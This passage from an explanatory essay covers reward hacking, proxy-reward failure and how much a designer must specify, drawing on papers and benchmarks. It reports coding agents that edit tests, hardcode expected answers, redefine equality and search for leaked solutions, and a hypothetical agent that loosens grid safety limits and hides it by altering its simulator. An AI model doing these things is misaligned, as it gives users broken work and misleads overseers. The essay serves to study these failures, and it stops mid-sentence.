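Writing a score for a single task is much easier. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) gives an example from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The point of the game is to finish the race quickly, but players earn their score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI trained an agent on this score, assuming the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average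 than human players. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores highly on a proxy for the goal in a way its designers didn't want.

Designers have good reason to reward intermediate steps as well as the final result, because frequent feedback greatly reduces the number of attempts an agent needs. Booth, Knox and colleagues report that experts typically design these rewards by ad hoc trial and error.

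DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for progress on the way to a goal. Shaping can change which policy is best, as it did here, but there is a safe form of it. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and rewards a move from *s* to *s′* with

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where *γ* is the discount factor. Say that Φ is the share of the course completed and *γ* is 1. A boat that gets from 20% to 30% of the course earns 0.1, and it loses the 0.1 again if it goes back, so a full circle earns nothing. This would have stopped the boat from circling, but it only helps a designer who already has the right score for the final result.

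Often the score for the final result leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four numbers, whose squares can't add up to more than 100 because users' attention and space on the page are limited. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy reward.

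Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The agent then shifts resources towards what the proxy includes, and none of the four can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy reward | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the agent does what its designers hoped, and the total value rises along with the proxy. After the second row, the proxy keeps rising but the total falls, and the website ends up worse than it was at the start.

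Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, everything the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted good is above its minimum, the agent can reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes. They also show that the damage can be unlimited. Roughly, if no achievable amount of the other goods can make up for one good falling forever, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided the omitted good can fall far enough.

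The proof assumes that all the goods compete for the same resources and that the agent optimises to the very end. In practice, some goods rise together, and most agents stop well short of the optimum. This helps to explain why crude scores are often useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can keep gaining if they update the proxy at regular intervals as the situation changes. But to do so on the website, somebody would have to notice that well-being was falling, and the designers left it out because it was so hard to measure. (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) asks how much a designer would have to specify in advance.)

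### Scores learned from people's choices

People who can't write down what makes an answer good can often say which of two answers is better. To turn such choices into a reward function, designers usually assume that they follow the Bradley–Terry model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a version of it that, slightly simplified, gives the probability that somebody prefers answer *i* to answer *j* as

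$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i - R_j)}}$$

where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. A difference of 1 makes it 73%, and a difference of 2 makes it 88%. A designer can also use the formula in reverse. If people prefer one answer 73% of the time, its reward should be about 1 higher.

The walker with the umbrella needed to know how much better one outcome was than another, which a ranking doesn't show. This method infers the size of the difference from how much people disagree about which outcome is better. But it assumes that people disagree less when the difference is larger, which isn't always true. Almost everyone prefers two dollars to one, although the difference hardly matters.

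In practice, a neural network called a reward model takes an answer as input and outputs its reward. Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded choices more probable, by reducing −log *P* for each choice, where *P* is the probability the choice has under the network's scores. Suppose the network scores the preferred answer 0.5 below the other one. The recorded choice then has a probability of 38%, and −log *P* is 0.97. If training moves the preferred answer to 2 above the other, the probability rises to 88% and −log *P* falls to 0.13. The finished reward model can score answers that nobody has compared, and designers use it to train a language model to give answers that score well.

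Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this last step goes on for too long. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and scored them with the gold model.

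One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. For this method, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ between the optimised answers and the original ones, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back to its starting level at *d* = *α*/*β*. With made-up values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the best choice is to pick from about 150 answers. Picking from about 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer, even though the proxy reward would be higher than ever. The researchers chose the formula after looking at values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

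Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models learned almost nothing. As a safeguard, many designers add a penalty for moving away from the original language model. This penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

Part of the shortfall is the bias that makes a planner overrate the plan it picks. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus a random error, and the true reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 above average on the proxy then has an expected true reward only 2 above average. Errors of this kind make the gain smaller than it looks but can't turn it into a loss, so Gao and colleagues conclude that something else must cause the fall in true reward. A likely cause is that heavy optimisation finds answers unlike those in the comparisons,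 and the reward model is wrong about them.

OpenAI found a harmless case of this in its own products. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), one of OpenAI's reward models gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so models trained with it learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained new models on those answers, and several of the new models mentioned such creatures excessively.

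More human judgements help less than one might hope. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, again with a large model in place of people. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence that the designer allows. On this formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons make possible would take a trillion. The formula also suggests a stopping rule, which is to let *K* grow no faster than log *M*. For the smallest reward models, a gain proportional to log *M* fitted the data about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. Both experiments also measured quality by a model's judgement, and people's real preferences may behave differently.

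### Tests that a computer can run

For some tasks, designers don't need people to judge the outcomes. When an agent writes code, designers can write tests that compare the code's output with the right answer, and reward the agent if every test passes. This is cheap and consistent, and AI companies rely on it heavily. But the agent gets the reward for passing the tests even if the program doesn't do what its user wants.

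*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often coding agents cheat to pass tests. It takes ordinary programming tasks and changes the tests to contradict the task description. For example, a test might require a program that recognises prime numbers to report that 7 isn't prime. The agents were told to follow the description, so they could pass only by cheating. When one expected answer was made wrong, GPT-5, then one of the strongest models, cheated on 76% of tasks from real software projects and 2.9% of short programming puzzles. Some agents edited the tests although they had been told not to. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

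The researchers then tried to reduce the cheating, using tasks whose tests also contradicted each other.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Real projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Real projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a person | Real projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

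The strictest instructions told the agent to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. The option to stop helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also made the agents do worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on ordinary tasks and prevented the simplest kind of cheating, though not the others.

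How often an agent hacks its reward also depends on what it can see. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 did so in 0.7% of runs on one collection of tasks and about 30% on another, where it could read the entire scoring program. METR adds that the tasks in the second collection may also have been harder, so visibility may not be the only reason for the difference. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) points out that most such tests cover a single fixed kind of task. There is still no general figure for how often agents hack their rewards.

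Newer agents have the same problem in larger programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programs to write, from a small file reader to an entire operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features but not tests that combined them. For a database, the visible tests checked searching, joining tables and grouping results separately, and the hidden tests used all three in one query. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests but a smaller share of the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models but never disappeared. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the program. Instead of a real compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line program that relied on memorised test inputs.

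Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is probably too broad. The memorised compiler is clearly reward hacking, but a database whose features don't work together may just be badly designed. In both cases, the user gets a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

Agents are more likely to look for a shortcut when a task is hard. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) asked recent models to make difficult repairs to large, well-known programs. The real solutions had long been public, but the test environment contained no copy of them. Nearly every model searched for one, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The models rarely did this on easy tasks. Gui argues that they learned the habit in training environments where the answer had been left accessible. That is plausible, since training would have rewarded every successful search, but the study didn't examine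 how the companies trained these models.

Other models can catch some reward hacking. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a language model acting as judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and that extra hidden tests added little. Their tasks were short puzzles, which may explain why hidden tests revealed so much more in SpecBench. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on real projects.

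### Outcomes that nobody can judge yet

In the examples so far, someone or something could look at the outcome and score it, but some outcomes take too long to arrive. A school, for example, wants its pupils to do well as adults. An agent that runs the school can't wait 20 years for each result, so its designers might reward it for high test scores, because past pupils with high scores went on to do well. The agent could then drill pupils for the test, which raises their scores but may not improve their later lives. The program in the seaside shop made the same mistake about sun cream and cold drinks. To value the test scores correctly, the agent would have to predict the effects of its way of raising them, which is the kind of prediction that trial and error had seemed to make unnecessary.

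An outcome can also be present and hidden. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, point out that people care about the state of the world, while an agent has only its observations. The value of what it has seen and done so far, *h*, is therefore an average over the states *s* that the world might be in:

$$\tilde U(h) = \sum_s P(s \mid h)\, U(s)$$

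Suppose a clean room is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, and a cleaning robot's camera shows a clean floor. The probability that the room really is clean is 95% if the robot vacuumed and zero if it swept the dust under the rug. A reward based on the camera gives 1 in both cases, whereas the formula gives 0.95 and 0. But to use the formula, the robot needs a world model that includes rugs and what may lie under them. In the extreme case, an agent could tamper with the camera or the reward signal itself, and then it could learn nothing about the room from its observations.

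Other outcomes are observable but too complicated to judge. Agents already write more code than anyone can review, so developers rely on tests. A person can check a large program piece by piece, but in SpecBench most of the pieces passed their tests and the failures appeared when they had to work together, so the person would have to predict from the pieces how the whole program will behave. In all these cases, the world model's errors affect *U* as well as *P*, and an agent that searches for high values will tend to find the errors in both.

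### When the world model changes

An agent that values states of the world has to identify those states through its world model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc pointed out that an agent's values can lose their meaning when it replaces that model with a better one. Suppose a robot's first model divides a house into a kitchen and a hall, and the robot's utility function *U* is 10 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. Its next model is more accurate and describes positions by exact coordinates. The new model contains nothing called "kitchen", so *U* no longer applies to any of its states.

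De Blanc proposed matching each new state to a mixture of old ones, choosing the mixture that makes the two models' predictions agree as closely as possible. The agent then values each new state at the weighted average of the old states' values. A point in the middle of the kitchen would get 10, and a point in the doorway that matches both places equally would get 5.

This seems reasonable for a house. It works less well when an old idea turns out to combine several things that the better model separates. For most of history, a person whose heart had stopped was dead, and nobody needed a more exact definition. Then ventilators made it possible to keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. This condition resembles life in one respect and death in another, so de Blanc's method might value it at half a life, even though nobody chose that value. Whether to call the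 condition death couldn't be settled by better biology, so people had to decide what had mattered to them about being alive.

Learned world models can make this worse, because the numbers inside them have no fixed meaning. If a designer attached values to MuZero's hidden states, further training could change what those states represent. MuZero avoids this problem because the game keeps supplying the true score, which the model only has to predict. An agent can't be corrected this way if no outside signal measures what it is meant to care about. A goal stated in ordinary language may be more stable, because the words stay the same and the agent can reinterpret them as its model changes.

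### Knowing what people want

Everitt and Hutter compared an advanced AI to a fairy-tale genie that grants wishes too literally. They thought this would be hard to avoid because nobody can list everything people value. The comparison fits current language models less well, because they have learned from text that the point of a boat race is to finish it and that sweeping dust under a rug isn't cleaning. A user can describe a goal in one sentence and usually rely on the model to fill in the rest.

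Models can also act on this understanding. In *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) tested agents on text-based adventure games that award points for reaching goals. In one game, a language model instructed to behave ethically recognised that killing a character would earn points and chose not to do it. Gabor and colleagues' judge likewise had to understand what the user wanted in order to recognise reward hacking. These results are good evidence against the fear that machines will fail to understand us, and that understanding removes much of the work that made Jeremy and CoastRunners difficult.

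A model that understands what people want will not necessarily pursue it. Suppose a coding model passes the tests on a hard task 20% of the time with an honest attempt and 80% of the time with a trick. If the model tries both equally often at first, reinforcement learning will reward the trick four times as often as honest work. This happens even if the model could explain why the user wouldn't want the trick, because the explanation isn't part of the score.

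Pan's results fit this account. Agents trained to earn points in the games behaved less morally than agents that chose their actions at random. In another experiment, GPT-4 revised its tweets over several rounds to make them more engaging. The tweets also became more toxic, even when the instructions forbade toxic tweets.

Instructions sometimes greatly reduce cheating, but not always. They cut GPT-5's cheating on puzzles from 92% to 1%. However, MIRI cites an evaluation in which a model hacked its reward in 80% of runs with the original instructions, and in 95% when asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended. Part of the difference may be that GPT-5 had been told to stop if the tests were wrong, which gave it an honest alternative to passing them.

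Designers can also make a language model's judgement of whether each result is what the user wanted part of the score. Such a judge would have given the boat in the lagoon a low score, and it can consider things that no designer thought to list. But once another model is trained against it, its judgement is a proxy reward like any other. Training will produce answers that the judge overrates, as it did with the goblins, and the judge may not be able to detect this from the answers alone. A more capable judge should allow more training before quality starts to fall, but designers still need some other way to tell whether the results are good so that they can find out when that happens.

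## How much must a designer specify before an agent can safely maximise an objective?

A language model's judgement can reflect far more than a score written by hand, but it is still a proxy. For a simplified model, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a proxy would need before a very capable agent could safely maximise it. The paper argues that in complicated environments no designer could supply that much information.

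### The model

The designer has a true reward function $r^*$, which gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1. An outcome is a whole course of events. For a coding agent, it includes every later request, error log and test result. Because $r^*$ is too complicated to write down, the designer gives the agent a proxy, $\hat r$, and never changes it. The agent then learns exactly how likely each outcome is under each policy, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

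The mutual information $I(r^*;\hat r)$ measures, in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. If the designer describes their preferences in a message of *k* bits, the proxy can't contain more than *k* bits of information about them.

Many bad results are not catastrophes, so the paper sets a threshold for catastrophe between two reference points. The first is the best result a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but mostly harmless. The second is the result of an agent that knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward function unrelated to what anyone wants, such as a random network that turns camera images into scores. A very capable robot with this reward function would rearrange the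 world to produce whichever images scored highest. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* draws the same contrast between a random policy, which can't do much harm, and a world in a random state, which would be a global catastrophe.

The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. The grid now has fewer outages but a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who thought of this trick could rule it out, but there are too many possible tricks to list.

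### The theorem and its proof

The limit depends on how easily an agent could bring about any one outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability that any policy gives it, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. Let *p* be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and $V^\dagger$ the threshold below which a result counts as catastrophic. The theorem is that an agent can reach the threshold only if

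$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\,D(V^\dagger\,\|\,b)$$

where *b*, the baseline, is roughly the true value that an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve. (Precisely, it is the mean of that value plus half its standard deviation.) The divergence *D* measures how far apart two probabilities are:

$$D(v\,\|\,b)=v\log_2\frac{v}{b}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-b}$$

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution. It also assumes that knowing which outcomes the agent could bring about doesn't help to tell which of them are good.

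Low attainability makes the designer's job harder. If the agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, the designer would only have to describe one good outcome. But the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to include a second choice in case the first is impossible, then a third, and so on. If each outcome is possible in only one environment out of a million, the agent will have to go through about a million choices to find one that is possible.

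The proof is easiest to follow when every outcome is worth either 0 or 1, the threshold is 0.5 and *p* is one in a million.

1. The proxy ranks all the outcomes. Averaged over the possible environments, the agent ends up with any particular one at most one time in a million.
2. At least a million outcomes therefore have to share the probability. The designer can hope for nothing better than an agent that always gets one of the top million. The expected true reward is then the share of good outcomes among them.
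3. To reach 0.5, half of the top million have to be good.
4. If the proxy contained no information, its top million would be a random sample. With a baseline of 1%, only about 10,000 of them would be good, instead of 500,000.
5. Raising the chance that an outcome is good from 1% to 50% takes at least *D*(0.5 ‖ 0.01) = 2.33 bits. Because the rewards are independent, information about one outcome doesn't help with any other, so the designer needs 2.33 bits for each of the million.

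If 1% of all outcomes are good, a random list of ten has about a one in 41 million chance of containing at least five good ones. A designer could draw up random lists until one met that standard, then send the agent its position in the sequence. That number would take about 25 bits because such lists are so rare. The formula gives a minimum of 23.

### From megabytes to terabytes

The total depends heavily on the baseline. The table keeps the threshold at 0.5 and *p* at one in a million.

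| Baseline *b* | Bits per outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.3 million bits (0.3 megabytes) |
| One in a million | 9 | 9 million bits (1.1 megabytes) |
| $2^{-1000}$ | 499 | About 500 million bits (62 megabytes) |
| $2^{-16{,}000{,}000}$ | 8 million | 8 trillion bits (1 terabyte) |

The first total, 2.3 million bits, is large but not prohibitive. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) points out that when people choose the better of two answers, each choice conveys at most 1 bit, so at least 2.3 million choices would be needed. At 30 seconds each, that is about ten years' work for one person, which a large company could easily pay for. Even 500 million choices, or about 2,000 years' work, might be affordable. But *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a figure in terabytes for its coding agent, and figures that large depend on baselines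 far smaller than 1%.

Baselines that small are natural if an agent with the wrong goal leaves the world in a random state. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a world in the building game Minecraft with a billion cells, each holding one of 440 kinds of block. The chance that random blocks form a particular 1,000-block house in a particular place is $440^{-1000}$, or about $2^{-8{,}781}$. Allowing the house to stand in any of a billion places raises this only to about $2^{-8{,}751}$.

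But an agent with an unrelated goal doesn't have to leave the world in a random state. It might get everything it wants from a small part of the world and leave people alone. If there is even a one in a million chance that it would do no harm, the baseline can't be below one in a million, and the theorem gives at most about 9 million bits. To justify a baseline of $2^{-1000}$, a designer would have to be more certain of disaster than anyone can reasonably be about an open environment. The terabytes are therefore best taken as a result about the model. (Attainability matters too. With a baseline of 1%, the total also reaches a terabyte if *p* is about one in 3.4 trillion.)

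Nobody else seems to have published a response to Marklund and colleagues' theorem so far, but they have since revised their definition of catastrophe. They now consider it problematic to define catastrophe by what a highly competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, because that is not obvious. They propose comparing the value an agent achieves with the value if nobody deploys an agent and with the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to people's preferences, such as random blocks in Minecraft. In one of their examples these two values are about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of the difference. This definition is clearer, and under it a robot that knocks over a vase has done harm without causing a catastrophe. But the number of bits in the theorem still depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would achieve.

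### Preferences with patterns

The assumption that outcomes have independent values is the least realistic part of the model. If values are independent, no general rule can identify the good outcomes, but real preferences include many such rules. A short rule like "nobody should die" excludes an enormous number of outcomes.

A second version of the theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula stays the same, except that *p* is now the attainability of the most attainable group. A group is easier to attain than any one of its members, so the designer needs fewer bits. If some group has an attainability of one in 100, a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 1% give a minimum of about 233 bits, which would fit in a few sentences.

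Patterns also make rewards easier to learn. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that a neural network can need less data than a table with a separate reward for every combination of state and action.

How much a designer must specify then depends on how many kinds of outcome people value for unrelated reasons, which nobody knows. General rules cover many outcomes, but they have exceptions. For example, "fewer outages" is a good rule for an energy grid, but not if someone reduces outages by loosening the safety limits. Grouping also doesn't capture outcomes whose values are similar but not identical, as most probably are.

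### What a pretrained model already knows

Designers no longer start from nothing, because a language model is trained on an enormous amount of text about what people like, fear, forbid and regret. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At the 3 bits per token that Toby Ord suggests for late pretraining, that is 45 trillion bits. Most of this has nothing to do with preferences, but even if only one ten-millionth of it did, that would be 4.5 million bits, more than the 2.3 million in the first row of the table.

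A designer may not have to supply much of the information about preferences personally. A short instruction such as "score this outcome as a decent person would" can draw on everything the model has learned. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts all the information about preferences in the proxy, wherever it came from.

But the information has to be in the proxy, since an agent that understands what people want doesn't necessarily pursue it. Using a language model's judgement as the proxy would put it there, and pretraining probably makes the theorem's minimum much easier to reach. It is less clear whether this would be safe, because a proxy with enough bits can still fail if they are the wrong ones. People have written much less about the strange situations that a very capable agent could create than about ordinary ones, so the model's judgement may be wrong about the outcomes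 the agent would choose. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), which studies how much two parties must communicate before they agree, also finds that the amount can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

### Small errors in the wrong place

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) count errors instead of bits. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, which gives four possible states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains collide, at 0. A proxy that gets the first three right but values the collision at 1.0 is wrong about only one state, but an agent that maximises it will crash the trains.

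Suppose values run from 0 to 1 and people consider no state perfect. Cross and colleagues prove that if the designer allows the proxy to be wrong about even one state, some permitted proxy is catastrophic, however many states there are. If people do consider some states perfect, the designer can allow more errors, because the agent may choose one of those states. With three perfect states among 1,000, a catastrophic proxy generally requires four errors.

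These results show that a catastrophic proxy exists, but not that training is likely to produce it. If an error gave the highest value to one of the four railway states at random, the agent would crash the trains one time in four. With a thousand states, only one of them a disaster, it would cause the disaster one time in a thousand.

Real errors are not random, though, and some common ones do a lot of damage. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. Van Roy describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent on people's choices between short clips of play. The agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stopped. People presumably preferred clips in which the player got closer to the key, and the training method therefore assigned value to being on the ladder itself.

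A simple case from the same lecture notes shows how much harm this confusion can do. An agent waits in an ordinary state, with a reward of 0, until it gets a chance to move to an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can reach the goal, which gives a reward of 20, and then it starts again. If the wait averages 100 steps, a full round takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or roughly 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal. Staying there earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, while going on earns only 21/102, or about 0.21. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst result possible.

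### Limiting the optimisation

The theorem describes an agent that knows its environment perfectly and always finds the best policy. No agent comes close to this in an open environment, and the proof doesn't show how capable an agent must be before it becomes dangerous. Many current systems stop learning before their release and then don't explicitly maximise anything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* leaves open whether such systems are safe.

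The paper also proves a more encouraging result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the proxy may contain, there is some proxy and some limit on optimisation that together do better than the best uninformed policy. The only condition is that some of the policies that look equally good in advance may turn out to be better than others. The limited agent makes the same kind of compromise as Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program, and chooses policy *π* with a probability proportional to

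$$P_0(\pi)\,e^{k\hat f(\pi)}$$

where $P_0$ spreads the probability evenly over the policies that looked best in advance, $\hat f(\pi)$ is the expected proxy reward of *π*, and *k* sets how strongly the agent optimises. With *k* at 0, it ignores the proxy.

Suppose the proxy correctly scores 999 of 1,000 policies, 500 at 0.6 and 499 at 0.4. The last policy is a disaster worth −1, but the proxy scores it at 1.

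| Strength *k* | Chance of the disaster | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.499 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.530 |
| 10 | 8.8% | 0.438 |
| 20 | 85% | −0.767 |
| No limit | 100% | −1 |

A little optimisation mostly shifts probability from the policies worth 0.4 to those worth 0.6, because there are so many of both. Stronger optimisation favours the single policy that the proxy overrates most. The theorem guarantees only that some *k* gives an improvement, which may be tiny. Its proof also uses a proxy whose errors are random noise, unlike the mistake about the ladder.

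The paper recommends staying close to the pretrained model and stopping training early, two limits that AI companies already use. Cross and colleagues suggest a third method, a quantilizer, which picks at random from a top fraction of the available actions. In the example above, picking from the top half of the policies gives an expected value of 0.597, while picking from the top 1% gives 0.44. Picking from the top half at most doubles the chance of picking any given policy compared with choosing at random from all of them, so disasters stay fairly rare if they are rare among ordinary policies.

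All these methods need a setting that designers can't work out from the proxy alone. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation becomes harmful, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit based on principle. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that waiting for the proxy reward to level off may mean stopping too late. In the table's example, somebody would have to notice that the disaster had become more likely while the risk was still 1%. If the disaster is irreversible, they can't learn this by letting it happen.

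A consequentialist agent might find a cure for cancer that nobody has thought of, but keeping its policy close to what people or existing models already do makes this less likely. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the agent against a set of plausible proxies. A trick that exploits a mistake in one proxy may then score badly on another, though this doesn't help if they all share the same mistake.

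### Learning preferences along the way

The theorem also assumes that the designer must specify everything in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* suggests that an agent could instead keep updating its proxy as it works, by getting comments from the designer on what it does, asking when it is unsure, and learning from the world around it. Marklund and colleagues note that the state of the world reveals a lot about what people want, because people have spent a long time shaping it. For example, if a vase is still standing in a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to knock it over.

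A designer could specify much less information if the agent could ask questions. The proxy needed a million entries because the designer didn't know which outcomes would be possible. An agent that has learned what is possible can propose an outcome it could bring about and ask whether it is good. If 1% of such outcomes are good, the agent will need to ask about 100 questions on average, instead of being given 2.3 million bits in advance. Van Roy gives the example of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The genie could have prevented the disaster by asking whether he meant food as well.

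This works only if the agent recognises which parts of its plan to ask about. The genie had to suspect that food was an exception, and the grid's coding agent would have to realise that its owners might object to looser safety limits. The designer also has to judge each proposal before the agent acts, usually from the agent's own description. An agent rewarded for approval has a reason to leave out whatever would make the designer say no.

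## Can an AI system do without judging its actions by their outcomes?

Designers already build systems that copy what people do, take steps that somebody approves of, or follow fixed rules. Each method spares the system some of the work of predicting outcomes, trying actions and valuing results, but often a person does that work instead.

### Copying what people do

A visitor who sees everyone in a city carrying an umbrella can take one too, without knowing the chance of rain or deciding how bad it is to get wet. Imitation learning works in a similar way. The designer collects examples of situations and of what people did in them. Training then makes those actions more probable by reducing

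$$-\log P(a \mid s)$$

for each action *a* that a person took in situation *s*. This formula contains no reward and no outcome, and the system doesn't have to try anything itself.

Imitation avoids all three difficulties because the people who supplied the examples have already dealt with them. They found out which actions work, sometimes after great losses. *Where do you get your capabilities from* calls imitation a shortcut. People write the correct answer after "2+2" more often than a wrong one, so a system that learns to imitate their text also learns some arithmetic. It also learns some of what people value, because they chose their actions to serve human purposes.

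But an imitator can't go far beyond the people it copies. In the essay, tailcalled (a pseudonym) expects imitation to match the best people in every field, and so to do somewhat better overall than any one person, but not to produce truly new abilities. Tailcalled concludes that all capabilities ultimately come from consequentialism, since every other method seems to get them from something that selected by results.

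An imitator can also get into situations that its examples don't cover. Suppose that at each step it has a 1% chance of making a mistake that puts it in a situation like this, and that it can't recover. Over 100 steps, it will spend an average of about 37 of them in such situations. If it could recover at once, it would spend only about one. Examples of people correcting their mistakes therefore help a lot, but somebody has to collect them.

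*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they had it. A system that did both would be such a poor imitation that anyone could tell it from a human, so better imitation should make this outcome less likely.

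The paper answers six objections. One is that training might find the idea "achieve this goal as well as possible" because it is simpler than "achieve this goal as a person would". The paper replies convincingly that even people's most careful work looks nothing like a perfect plan that starts by taking over the world, so the simpler idea would fit the examples badly. A system clever enough to take over the world should also be clever enough to notice the bad fit.

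Another objection is that part of the network might have its own goals, imitate people well during training, and act on those goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's only useful contribution during training would be to let the rest of the network imitate people, so training should put it to better use. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive. It relies on training to remove parts that contribute little, which training doesn't always do.

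The conclusion applies only to systems trained purely to imitate people, and it covers extinction but not ordinary harm. People lie and commit fraud, so a good imitator of people in general could do the same.

### Approving each step

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which happens to be right. If an AI system did the same, a trainer who checked only the answer would reward the method. In process supervision, a person or another model scores each step instead, and would mark this one as wrong. The system also gets feedback more often, so it can learn from fewer attempts.

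An agent scored on each step can still plan for the total, though. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the scores over the whole run, so a low-scoring step can raise the total if it makes later steps score higher. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that the policy with the highest total of step scores is guaranteed to get the best outcome only if no action that leads to a worse outcome ever ranks first on that total, even in a tie. The potential-based rewards described earlier preserve the best actions in this way, but if the score for the outcome is a flawed proxy, they preserve its flaws too.

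Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method from Google DeepMind that stops the adding up. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step *t* with the highest expected value of

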